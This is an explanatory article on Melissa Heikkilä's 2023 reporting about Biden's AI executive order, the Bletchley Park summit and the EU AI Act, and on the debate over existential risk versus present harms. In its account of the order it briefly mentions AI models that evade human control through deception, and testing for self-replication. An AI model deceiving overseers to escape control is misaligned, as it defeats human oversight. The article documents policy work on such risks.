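# Melissa Heikkilä's coverage of the Bletchley AI Safety Summit and the Biden executive order

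## Heikkilä's beat and the policy week of October 30, 2023

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist from Finland who covered artificial intelligence for MIT Technology Review in 2023, while governments in Washington, London and Brussels were working out how to respond to it. On October 30, just after the White House released an order on AI and two days before a British summit on AI safety, she argued that the idea of AI as an "existential risk", a threat to humanity's survival, was coming to dominate public debate. This worried her because a focus on hypothetical future harms, she wrote in *People shouldn't pay such a high price for calling out AI harms* (2023), "takes attention from the very real harms AI is causing today."

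Her coverage that autumn followed three pieces of policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set rules for how federal agencies handle AI and some new requirements for the companies that build it. The UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park produced the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks. The EU AI Act, which sets duties and bans according to the risk of each use, reached political agreement in December. By then her tone had softened a little. In her December 18 newsletter, *Four trends that changed AI in 2023*, she credited the attention to extreme harm with prompting important policy conversations and spurring lawmakers to act.

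### A Brussels policy reporter

Heikkilä came to AI through policy. Before joining MIT Technology Review in May 2022, she worked at the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, as an assistant news editor at The Economist, and as a technology reporter and AI correspondent at Politico Europe, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkila as AI correspondent*. Her biography on the magazine's events site, *Melissa Heikkilä*, describes her as a senior reporter covering AI "and how it is changing our society". The Financial Times has since hired her as its AI correspondent.

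Heikkilä's Politico article of April 14, 2021, *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence*, described a draft of the AI Act that Politico had obtained a week before the European Commission published the official version. The draft would ban some uses of AI and keep other systems off the European market unless they met the Commission's standards. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover. Verdict, a technology news site, credited Politico with breaking the news of the leak, and Heikkilä has the byline on Politico's story.

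In *Why the Stories We Tell About AI Matter with Melissa Heikkilä*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she recalled watching the law take shape, from "the intense lobbying" and the speculation to the first draft and the negotiations. She had first reported on the text more than two and a half years before negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023.

In the same interview with The Good Robot, Heikkilä said she was "kind of done" with generative AI after six months of everyone talking about it. She wanted to write about surveillance technology, which she thought people had forgotten, and about how public bodies use AI. She complained of rushed stories that repeat a "ready-made narrative from a tech company", and of reporters who write as if a chatbot could see or speak. She called this "free PR" for the developers. She was therefore already suspicious of the stories companies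 tell about their own technology before the policy week, when she described existential risk as a narrative "pushed by Silicon Valley".

Heikkilä, who is half Chinese, had experienced such a harm herself with Lensa, an app that turns selfies into AI-generated avatars. It gave her highly sexualized pictures when she entered herself as a woman, but when she entered herself as a man, her avatars were clothed and looked like her, and some were chefs or doctors. She attributed the difference to pornography in the training data and to the filters the developers had written for each sex. One person's trial of one app can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the kind of harm she had in mind in October, in which a product already on the market is already hurting someone.

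She regularly published these views in The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, which went out on Mondays (Williams, 2023). The autumn issues open with a first-person essay, followed by short items and links to other people's reporting. The format matters when quoting her because her news articles mostly report what others think, while in the newsletter she can give her own opinion, such as "This is concerning."

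### From October 30 to December 9

On Monday, October 30, the White House issued the executive order along with a fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Heikkilä called the order the most far-reaching bit of AI regulation the US had yet produced.

The other announcement came from the G7, whose members agreed on a code of conduct for AI companies to limit the harms and risks of AI systems. They had begun talks on it in Hiroshima that May. Heikkilä gave the code a single sentence and put the word "voluntary" in brackets. That brevity seems about right, since a company that ignored the code might embarrass itself but no regulator could fine it.

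The summit followed on Wednesday and Thursday, November 1 and 2, at Bletchley Park, a former codebreaking base near London. Chan and Lawless (2023) reported for the Associated Press that delegates from 28 nations, including the US and China, agreed on the first day to work together to contain potentially "catastrophic" risks from AI. The EU joined them, which explains why *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, a LessWrong forum summary, gives the number of signatories as 29. The law firm White & Case lists US Vice President Kamala Harris, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen among the participants. As the meeting closed, Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, for Time, that British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced, with few details, that AI labs would give governments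 early access to their systems. By then, the British hosts had arranged for South Korea to hold the next summit six months later, with France to follow.

Heikkilä's newsletter went out before the Declaration and the summit speeches. When she wrote that the week's events suggested existential risk was gaining ground, she was drawing on the order, the code and the run-up to the summit. Her claim was about the direction of public debate, not what the delegates agreed.

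The summit is the strongest evidence for that claim among her three events. It concentrated on the most advanced systems, which some scientists consider a possible danger to humanity's existence, as Chan and Lawless noted. The order is weaker evidence because Biden also used it to warn of "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", the kinds of harm she thought were losing out. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) quoted that passage that week.

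The AI Act was still under negotiation in Brussels. During the summit, CJR reported that some European lawmakers hoped to finalize the law by the end of the year and adopt it early in 2024, before elections in June. Some EU countries still disagreed over parts of it, and the timetable looked unlikely to hold. Negotiators nevertheless reached a political deal on the main terms over December 8 and 9. The European Parliament and the member states still had to vote on a final text before it became law.

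### What the terms mean

The British government focused its summit on "frontier AI". Officials used the term in an October 25 discussion paper, quoted by White & Case, for highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". OpenAI's GPT-4 was the obvious example in 2023. Because the frontier moves as the technology improves, a model that was at the frontier then is now far behind it.

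The definition of frontier AI also excludes single-purpose systems, such as facial recognition used by police, even when they work badly. By choosing the term, the hosts had settled part of the summit's agenda in advance.

Existential risk, in its strict sense, is the risk that AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Sunak gave an example in a speech at the Royal Society in late October. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* quotes him saying "there is even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely", but only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

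In her December newsletter, Heikkilä described the hypothesis more loosely, saying that people will one day build an AI far smarter than humans and that this "could lead to grave consequences". Grave consequences need not mean the end of humanity, so her wording makes it harder to tell which fears she thought overblown and which she thought merely premature.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already cause. Heikkilä's standard example came from Joy Buolamwini, a researcher and activist she interviewed that autumn. The interview, published in MIT Technology Review as *Joy Buolamwini*, discusses "Gender Shades", a paper Buolamwini wrote with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. "Gender Shades" found that facial recognition products then on the market often failed on Black and brown people, especially Black women. Google, IBM and Microsoft later improved their software and backed away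 from selling it to law enforcement.

The interview credits that change to Buolamwini's research and advocacy, not to a new law. Still, Buolamwini opposes letting technology companies write the rules that apply to them, because she believes this would repeat the mistake that allowed biased systems to thrive.

That disagreement stems from the difference between a binding rule and a voluntary commitment. A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with penalties, such as the fines in the 2021 draft of the AI Act, while a voluntary commitment, such as the G7 code, is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

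Biden issued the executive order because, as CJR explained, a law had no chance of passing. In MIT Technology Review's *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*, Tate Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä reported that the order required some developers to share safety test results with the government. They added that it lacked specifics on enforcement and that a future president could overturn it at any time.

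### Five articles and newsletters

Five of Heikkilä's pieces deal with these events: the interview, two issues of The Algorithm, and two short explainers she worked on, which set out new policies for general readers. One explainer covers the executive order. The other, *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*, followed the December deal.

| Text | Date | Author | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
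| Joy Buolamwini | October 2023 | Heikkilä | Interview |
| Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI | October 30, 2023 | Tate Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä | Explainer |
| People shouldn't pay such a high price for calling out AI harms | October 30, 2023 | Heikkilä | Newsletter |
| Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act | December 2023 | Heikkilä | Explainer |
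| Four trends that changed AI in 2023 | December 18, 2023 | Heikkilä | Newsletter |

None of the five pieces is a dispatch from Bletchley Park. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä share the byline on the executive order article, so its criticisms belong to both. In the interview, Buolamwini, not Heikkilä, complains that "we're giving so many companies a free pass."

The two women do agree in print on one point. In the October newsletter, Heikkilä quotes Buolamwini's memoir, *Unmasking AI*, in which Buolamwini argues that AI systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". Heikkilä makes much the same argument herself in the preceding sentence.

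Heikkilä's complaint that week was about who got heard as well as which risks got attention. The remarks on existential risk take up only two short paragraphs near the top of that newsletter, and most of the rest is about what happens to people who speak up about AI harms. Buolamwini told Heikkilä about fending off Amazon's public attacks on her research, and in her memoir she describes checking herself into an emergency room with severe exhaustion. Heikkilä wrote that people who point out problems with AI often face aggressive criticism online and pushback from their own employers. Meanwhile, she wrote, the people trying to change which risks are discussed and regulated had grown louder than ever and had won the attention of lawmakers such as Sunak.

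## Her report on the Biden executive order

Heikkilä and Ryan-Mosley published their explainer on the executive order the same day Heikkilä's newsletter went out, and summarized it the next morning in Williams's daily newsletter for the magazine. They wrote that the order would require AI companies to be more transparent about how their models work and would set new standards, "most notably for labeling AI-generated content." Experts disagreed over whether the order did enough about AI's immediate harms.

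Their doubts about the order have proved sound. They thought watermarks were unreliable and enforcement vague, and they pointed out that a later president could revoke it entirely, which happened within fifteen months. They were less accurate about the order's main requirement for AI companies, reporting to the government.

### The duty to report

Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä wrote that developers would have to share the results of safety tests on a new model if those results pointed to a possible danger to national security. This implies that a company tests its model first and contacts the government only if the results are worrying. Under the official text, which the Federal Register (2023) published on November 1, companies must start reporting earlier, whatever the test results.

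The White House's text of Executive Order 14110 (2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Section 4.2). The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that automate powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

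Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computing the training will take, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do. The order used the amount of computing as the trigger until the Commerce Department could set its own criteria. In the table below, an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
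|---|---|
| An AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with fast internal networking | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

A cluster exactly at the threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs fall short of that speed and take longer. According to CJR, a White House spokesperson said the rules would probably apply only to new models.

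A company above the threshold had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the files needed to run a copy) and how it kept them secure. It had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and any steps it had taken to fix the problems. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

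All of this information went to the government, so the "transparency" that Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä described did not extend to the public. Section 4.2 also did not let officials block a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On the Executive Order* that a company training a model above the threshold had to report it and its safety precautions but could otherwise do what it wanted.

The article's inaccuracy may come from the White House fact sheet, which applied the duty to any foundation model "that poses a serious risk to national security", among other dangers. Even there, companies had to notify the government during training and share the results of all their red-team tests. Mowshowitz noticed that the fact sheet left out the computing thresholds, which he considered the most important part of the order.

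Section 4.2 of the order is mostly about reporting, although CJR described the order as compelling companies to test their systems. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its testing guidance, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, hacking, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. A company that had done none had no results to report. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute whom CJR quoted, worried that the rule might therefore discourage testing.

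Broughel's concern was reasonable, although the largest developers had already promised to test. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä wrote that the order built on voluntary requirements the White House had set "back in August", but the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is dated July 21, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to internal and external security testing before release. More companies joined in September, bringing the total to 15, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What You Need to Know About Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023). The mistake doesn't affect Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä's point that the order went further than these promises. In October, Biden made compulsory some of the information sharing with governments that the companies had volunteered in July.

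Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents typically use in national emergencies. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä called this surprising. Aram Gavoor of George Washington University said in the *Washington Examiner*'s *Biden executive order on artificial intelligence faces enforcement obstacles* that such a wide application might go beyond the act and invite legal challenges. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leaders react to White House executive order on AI*, said it was unclear how far agencies could stretch their legal authority to enforce many of the provisions. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä's complaint about missing enforcement detail was fair, since Section 4.2 set no penalty for a company that failed to report.

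### Labels and watermarks

Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä emphasized labeling, but the order did less about it than the White House suggested. The administration promised in its fact sheet that federal agencies would use watermarking and authentication tools so that Americans could recognize genuine government messages. The order itself gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing tools and another 180 to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more days to issue guidance to agencies on labeling their own content. If each office had used all its time, agencies would have received that guidance in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

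Heikkilä and Ryan-Mosley reported that the order didn't require companies or agencies to use the technology. Ryan-Mosley repeated the point in a follow-up column, which the research institute TRAILS reposted as *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*. The experts the two reporters interviewed were still generally encouraged by the provisions on standards and labeling.

They doubted whether the tools worked. In a passage that the broadcasting trade site NAB Amplify quotes, they wrote that watermarks were "still very much works in progress" and that AI detection tools were "still easy to fool". A watermark is a hidden signal that the AI developer adds when the content is made, for software to look for later. A detector examines a finished text or image and guesses whether a machine made it.

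Detectors had a poor record by then. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, six months after launch. According to Techopedia, it had identified 26 percent of AI-written texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. At those rates, if a teacher ran 1,000 essays through it and AI had written 100 of them, it would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the human ones, so about three quarters of the flagged essays would be human-written.

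Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork but have other weaknesses. A mark has to survive editing without noticeably changing the content, and RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) treats this trade-off as basic to any watermarking system. Text is especially difficult to watermark because anyone can reword a paragraph and it has less room than an image for changes people won't notice, as the law firm Cravath's *Watermarking of AI Generated Text* (2023) explains. Scott Aaronson developed a scheme at OpenAI that puts a statistical signal into the text that only someone who knows the method can detect.

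Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who had conducted two studies of watermarking, was more pessimistic. He told Ryan-Mosley that errors were so common that the marks provided "basically zero information." He also worried that an adversary could put a hidden White House watermark on a fake message, which people would then trust more than if watermarks didn't exist.

The White House also favored attaching a record of where a piece of content came from, an approach Feizi had not studied. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the group the administration planned to work with, uses cryptography to log which camera took a picture and which programs edited it. This can help an honest publisher prove that a photo is real, but it depends on camera makers, software companies and social media platforms all taking part.

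DiResta and Willner (2023), in *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, strongly supported watermarking but raised a problem that better technology wouldn't solve. Renée DiResta studied online manipulation at Stanford, and Dave Willner had recently left his job as OpenAI's head of trust and safety. They pointed out that many of the worst harms, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, came from open-source models, whose users can leave the watermark out. If people learn to rely on watermarks, they may mistake unmarked fakes for authentic content. People were already making the opposite error in the Israel-Hamas war, dismissing authentic images of atrocities because an AI detector had flagged them as fake. DiResta and Willner wanted the government to put more effort into teaching the public to judge what it sees.

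This objection applies as much in 2026 as in 2023, because even a perfect watermark can't identify content whose maker never added one. Governments are still at an early stage with watermarking. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked for best-practice guidance on watermarking the state's own AI-generated images and video, according to RightsTech's *CA's Newsom Issues AI Executive Order After Trump Push* (2026). Biden's order began much the same task two and a half years earlier.

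### How much the order did

Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä judged that the White House's approach "remains friendly to Silicon Valley", favoring innovation and competition over restriction. The order didn't require companies to get a license to build a model, however large. Some in the industry welcomed the order. Linda Moore, president of the technology trade group TechNet, told Axios in *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) that it would strengthen American leadership in AI.

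Others in the industry were furious. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, titled his response *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. The education company DeepLearning.AI liked much of the order but argued in *White House Moves to Regulate AI* that it was wrong to focus on foundation models, because reporting requirements burden basic technology regardless of how people use it.

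Mowshowitz's reading helps explain why the order could look both friendly and threatening. He thought it mostly required reports, almost all from within the government, and that these prepared the way for rules that might come later. Someone who wanted no regulation of AI therefore had reason to dislike the order, even though it restricted very little at the time. "Friendly" still seems the right word for where it left the companies in October 2023.

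The order did have some force outside section 4.2. Agencies that fund life-science research were to make their grants conditional on buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A laboratory that wanted federal money would have had to comply, without a new law from Congress. Lee Tiedrich, who studies AI policy at Duke University, had this kind of measure in mind when she praised the order in IEEE Spectrum as a "creative" package that stayed within the powers of the executive branch. Her Duke colleague Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the order was "kind of what we were hoping for".

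The order took a softer approach to present harms, Heikkilä's particular concern. Its new duties on AI developers concerned weapons, hacking and loss of control. For discrimination, the White House offered guidance to landlords and federal contractors, training for civil rights investigators, and best practices for police and courts. This difference supports her view that extreme risks were gaining ground, more than Biden's language about bias would suggest. But a reasonable explanation is that housing discrimination was already illegal, so officials could enforce existing law against a landlord's algorithm, while no law required an AI company to report a dangerous model.

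### Revocation and the voluntary order that followed

Only Congress could have given the reporting duty a firmer basis, and Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, told Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä not to expect it to act soon. She called Congress "deeply polarized and even dysfunctional", a remark CJR took from their article. Her forecast held up, as the White House was still only proposing national AI legislation in March 2026, which Kraus (2026) described in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*.

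Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which canceled a batch of Biden's orders. Some accounts, including Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*, give the date as January 23, probably because Trump signed his own AI order, number 14179, that day. He later cited Order 14179 in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

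The instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports ended with the order, but some cooperation continued. Frontier developers share information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. The Next Web lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that were already letting the center test models before release.

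Trump then moved partway back toward Biden's position. In early June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which Urwin's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (2026) calls a modest shift from his largely deregulatory approach. According to the Federal Register text, the order directed officials to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump pulled that draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies competing with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

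Trump's order went further in one respect than section 4.2 of Biden's, which had entitled the government to information about a model but not to the model itself. It also changed the test for which models were included. Officials would measure a model's hacking ability in a classified process, whereas Biden's order had counted the computing used in training. But a company can refuse to take part. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* points out that Trump's order ruled out any reading that would create a mandatory requirement. A critic at Just Security considered this the order's main flaw, since a voluntary scheme can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound."

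## Her criticism of the existential-risk focus before the Bletchley summit

In her October 30 newsletter, Heikkilä made a short argument in four steps, although she didn't number them:

1. Silicon Valley is pushing a narrative about existential risk, which is coming to dominate public debate.
2. Attention to hypothetical future harms takes attention away from the harms AI already causes.
3. People who speak up about present harms pay a personal price.
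4. Lawmakers therefore risk hearing mostly one side.

The claim about attention, the distraction argument, was already common. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes nine people and publications that made it between June and November 2023. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Buolamwini's version is easier to test than Heikkilä's because anyone can check where money and lawmakers' time went.

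The summit partly confirmed Heikkilä's warning. Governments agreed that bias and privacy mattered, but planned their joint work around the most advanced models. Later research gives less support to the distraction argument, at least as a claim about the general public.

### Who was pushing the narrative

Heikkilä was right that the idea had reached the top of the British government. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given four days before her newsletter, Sunak (2023) quoted a May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over the risk, but argued that leaders had to take it seriously, partly because so many of the biggest developers were warning about it.

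Still, "pushed by Silicon Valley" is too simple. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, also signed the statement, and Hinton had quit Google to warn about the dangers. Some technology executives also made Heikkilä's argument. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges".

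Meta had its own reasons to say so. It let anyone download its Llama 2 model for free, and delegates at Bletchley were wary of open models because nobody can withdraw one after discovering a dangerous ability. Michael Frank, writing in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought this wariness was aimed almost entirely at Llama 2. A company in that position benefits if governments worry less about extreme risks. Commercial interest could push a company toward either side of the argument, so it doesn't show which side is right.

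### Buolamwini and the price of speaking up

Heikkilä's main evidence of harm to individuals was her interview with Buolamwini for MIT Technology Review. Buolamwini had turned from criticizing facial recognition to criticizing foundation models, which companies train on huge amounts of material from the internet, including copyrighted work and personal information. She called this practice "data colonialism" and said it showed a "full disregard for consent". She expected companies to scrape her book, poems, voice and PhD dissertation.

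These complaints are about the same frontier AI models that the summit was about to discuss. The summit could have covered Buolamwini's question about what companies had taken to build them, along with the delegates' interest in what the models might become able to do.

Heikkilä concluded that if the culture around AI silences other voices, "that comes at a price to us all." She was struck by the toll that speaking up had taken on Buolamwini, but the details she gave suggest that overwork was partly responsible. Before Buolamwini went to the emergency room, she had been campaigning, founding a nonprofit, attending congressional hearings and writing her dissertation all at once. Amazon's public attacks on Buolamwini's research are better evidence of hostility.

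In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, Heikkilä (2022) described how Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, began having regular breakdowns and took medical leave. Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in teams like Mitchell's. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a similar team at Twitter, said in the same article that she had "burned out really hard at one point", according to IAPP's *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022).

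None of this shows that the focus on existential risk was to blame. Amazon was defending a product, and Mitchell's breakdowns came before public interest in extinction surged in spring 2023. A researcher who embarrassed a large company would face the same treatment even if everyone stopped talking about superintelligence. Heikkilä had good reason to fear that lawmakers would hear too little from such researchers, but she had found a second cause of this, separate from distraction by existential risk.

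### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The guest list partly supported her criticism. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met at the British Library because they weren't invited to Bletchley. The exceptions included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works largely on present harms. *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, from the British industry body ADS, lists it among the participants.

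*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers both kinds of risk. The signatories wrote that fairness, accountability, "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection" needed attention and called all these issues "critically important". In the next paragraph they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. The declaration doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction".

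The plans for action were less balanced and gave more attention to frontier AI. On bias and privacy, the signatories welcomed work already under way in other international bodies. On frontier AI, they set their own agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies that included safety testing and more transparency from developers.

*Attention on existential risk from AI* counts three of the summit's four roundtables on risk as related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The post's author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk camp, accepted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns. But the hosts had said in advance that they chose this focus because other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias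 and misinformation. The author found this reasonable and compared it to an environmental summit that discusses climate change, a global problem, and leaves litter to local authorities.

That defense works only if somebody does pick up the litter. Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture, pointed out that Britain was already using this poorly understood technology on its citizens, for example in policing. She added that the police minister had just endorsed facial recognition as part of the government's summit. Buolamwini had found bias in this kind of technology.

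US Vice President Harris voiced Heikkilä's concern on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, then asked about harms on a smaller scale. When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes and a young father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition. She said governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

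Harris gave the speech at the US embassy in London and joined the summit at Bletchley Park the next day. The victims of present harms seem to have had a powerful advocate in her that week. She also announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

### The testing agreement and the new institute

The summit's most practical result was a November 2 agreement to test new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Ten countries and the EU took part, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China, which had signed the Declaration the day before, isn't listed as a participant. Governments said only that they would "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and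 no company took on a legal duty.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the agreement a landmark because, until then, only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. He had said the week before that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework". Buolamwini similarly worried about letting technology companies write their own rules. Sunak wanted government experts to examine the models, but they would need the companies' cooperation to get access.

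Those experts would work at the AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched the same day. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would study everything from present harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, and might build tools to check training data for bias. The United States set up its own institute that week.

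Britain later narrowed that remit. In February 2025 a new Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the best evidence for Heikkilä's fear, since an official body explicitly dropped one of her central concerns. But the government's new priorities were cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, some of which are also present harms. Concern about national security seems to have displaced bias at least as much as fear of extinction did.

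### How critics and safety advocates responded

Others shared Heikkilä's criticism. Days before the summit, experts at a Royal Society event said the emphasis on existential risk was taking attention from harms already happening, Computer Weekly reported. The dispute continued throughout the opening day at Bletchley, where some participants worried openly that "AI doomers" would dominate, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*.

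Afterwards, the researchers King's College London consulted were divided about the summit. Peta Masters suspected leading developers of exaggerating their products' abilities and dangers to stay "in the driver's seat". Juan Grigera called the summit a missed opportunity because it left out the workers and communities AI affects most. Their colleague Raquel Iniesta thought it had exceeded expectations for a first meeting and had raised most of the real issues, including the place of human values. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and said that working on frontier risks did not exclude working on existing ones.

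Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the Declaration for another reason. He thought governments had made existential fears respectable by signing it, and he titled his piece *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*.

People who took existential risk seriously wanted more than the summit delivered. One commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, was impressed by the list of signatories but hoped for later agreements "with teeth". Six months later, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reported a warning from a group of leading AI scientists that world leaders had made too little progress since Bletchley. One of the scientists, Jan Brauner, complained that the field was still treating "safety and ethics as an afterthought".

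### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines to sound like The New York Times.

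Participants then rated different risks. In the third study they judged whether AI could cause each harm, how likely it was within ten years, and how serious it would be. If the distraction argument were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines on those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

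| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
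| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, although only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the third study, which was larger but included no British participants. The headlines did raise participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely.

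Some readers thought this settled the question. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines in a survey is also very different from following months of news coverage.

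More importantly, Heikkilä was worried about lawmakers. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a government planning a two-day summit has to choose what to discuss and whom to invite. Officials can turn their attention to something else even if public concern stays the same. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Existential risk may therefore have influenced a few politicians and officials more than it influenced voters, which a survey of voters would not show.

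*Attention on existential risk from AI* looked at laws, grants and internet searches in 2023. Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy technology, among other subjects, since extinction became a popular topic. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In the search data, greater interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most topics, but it went with slightly more interest in her organization and less in copyright.

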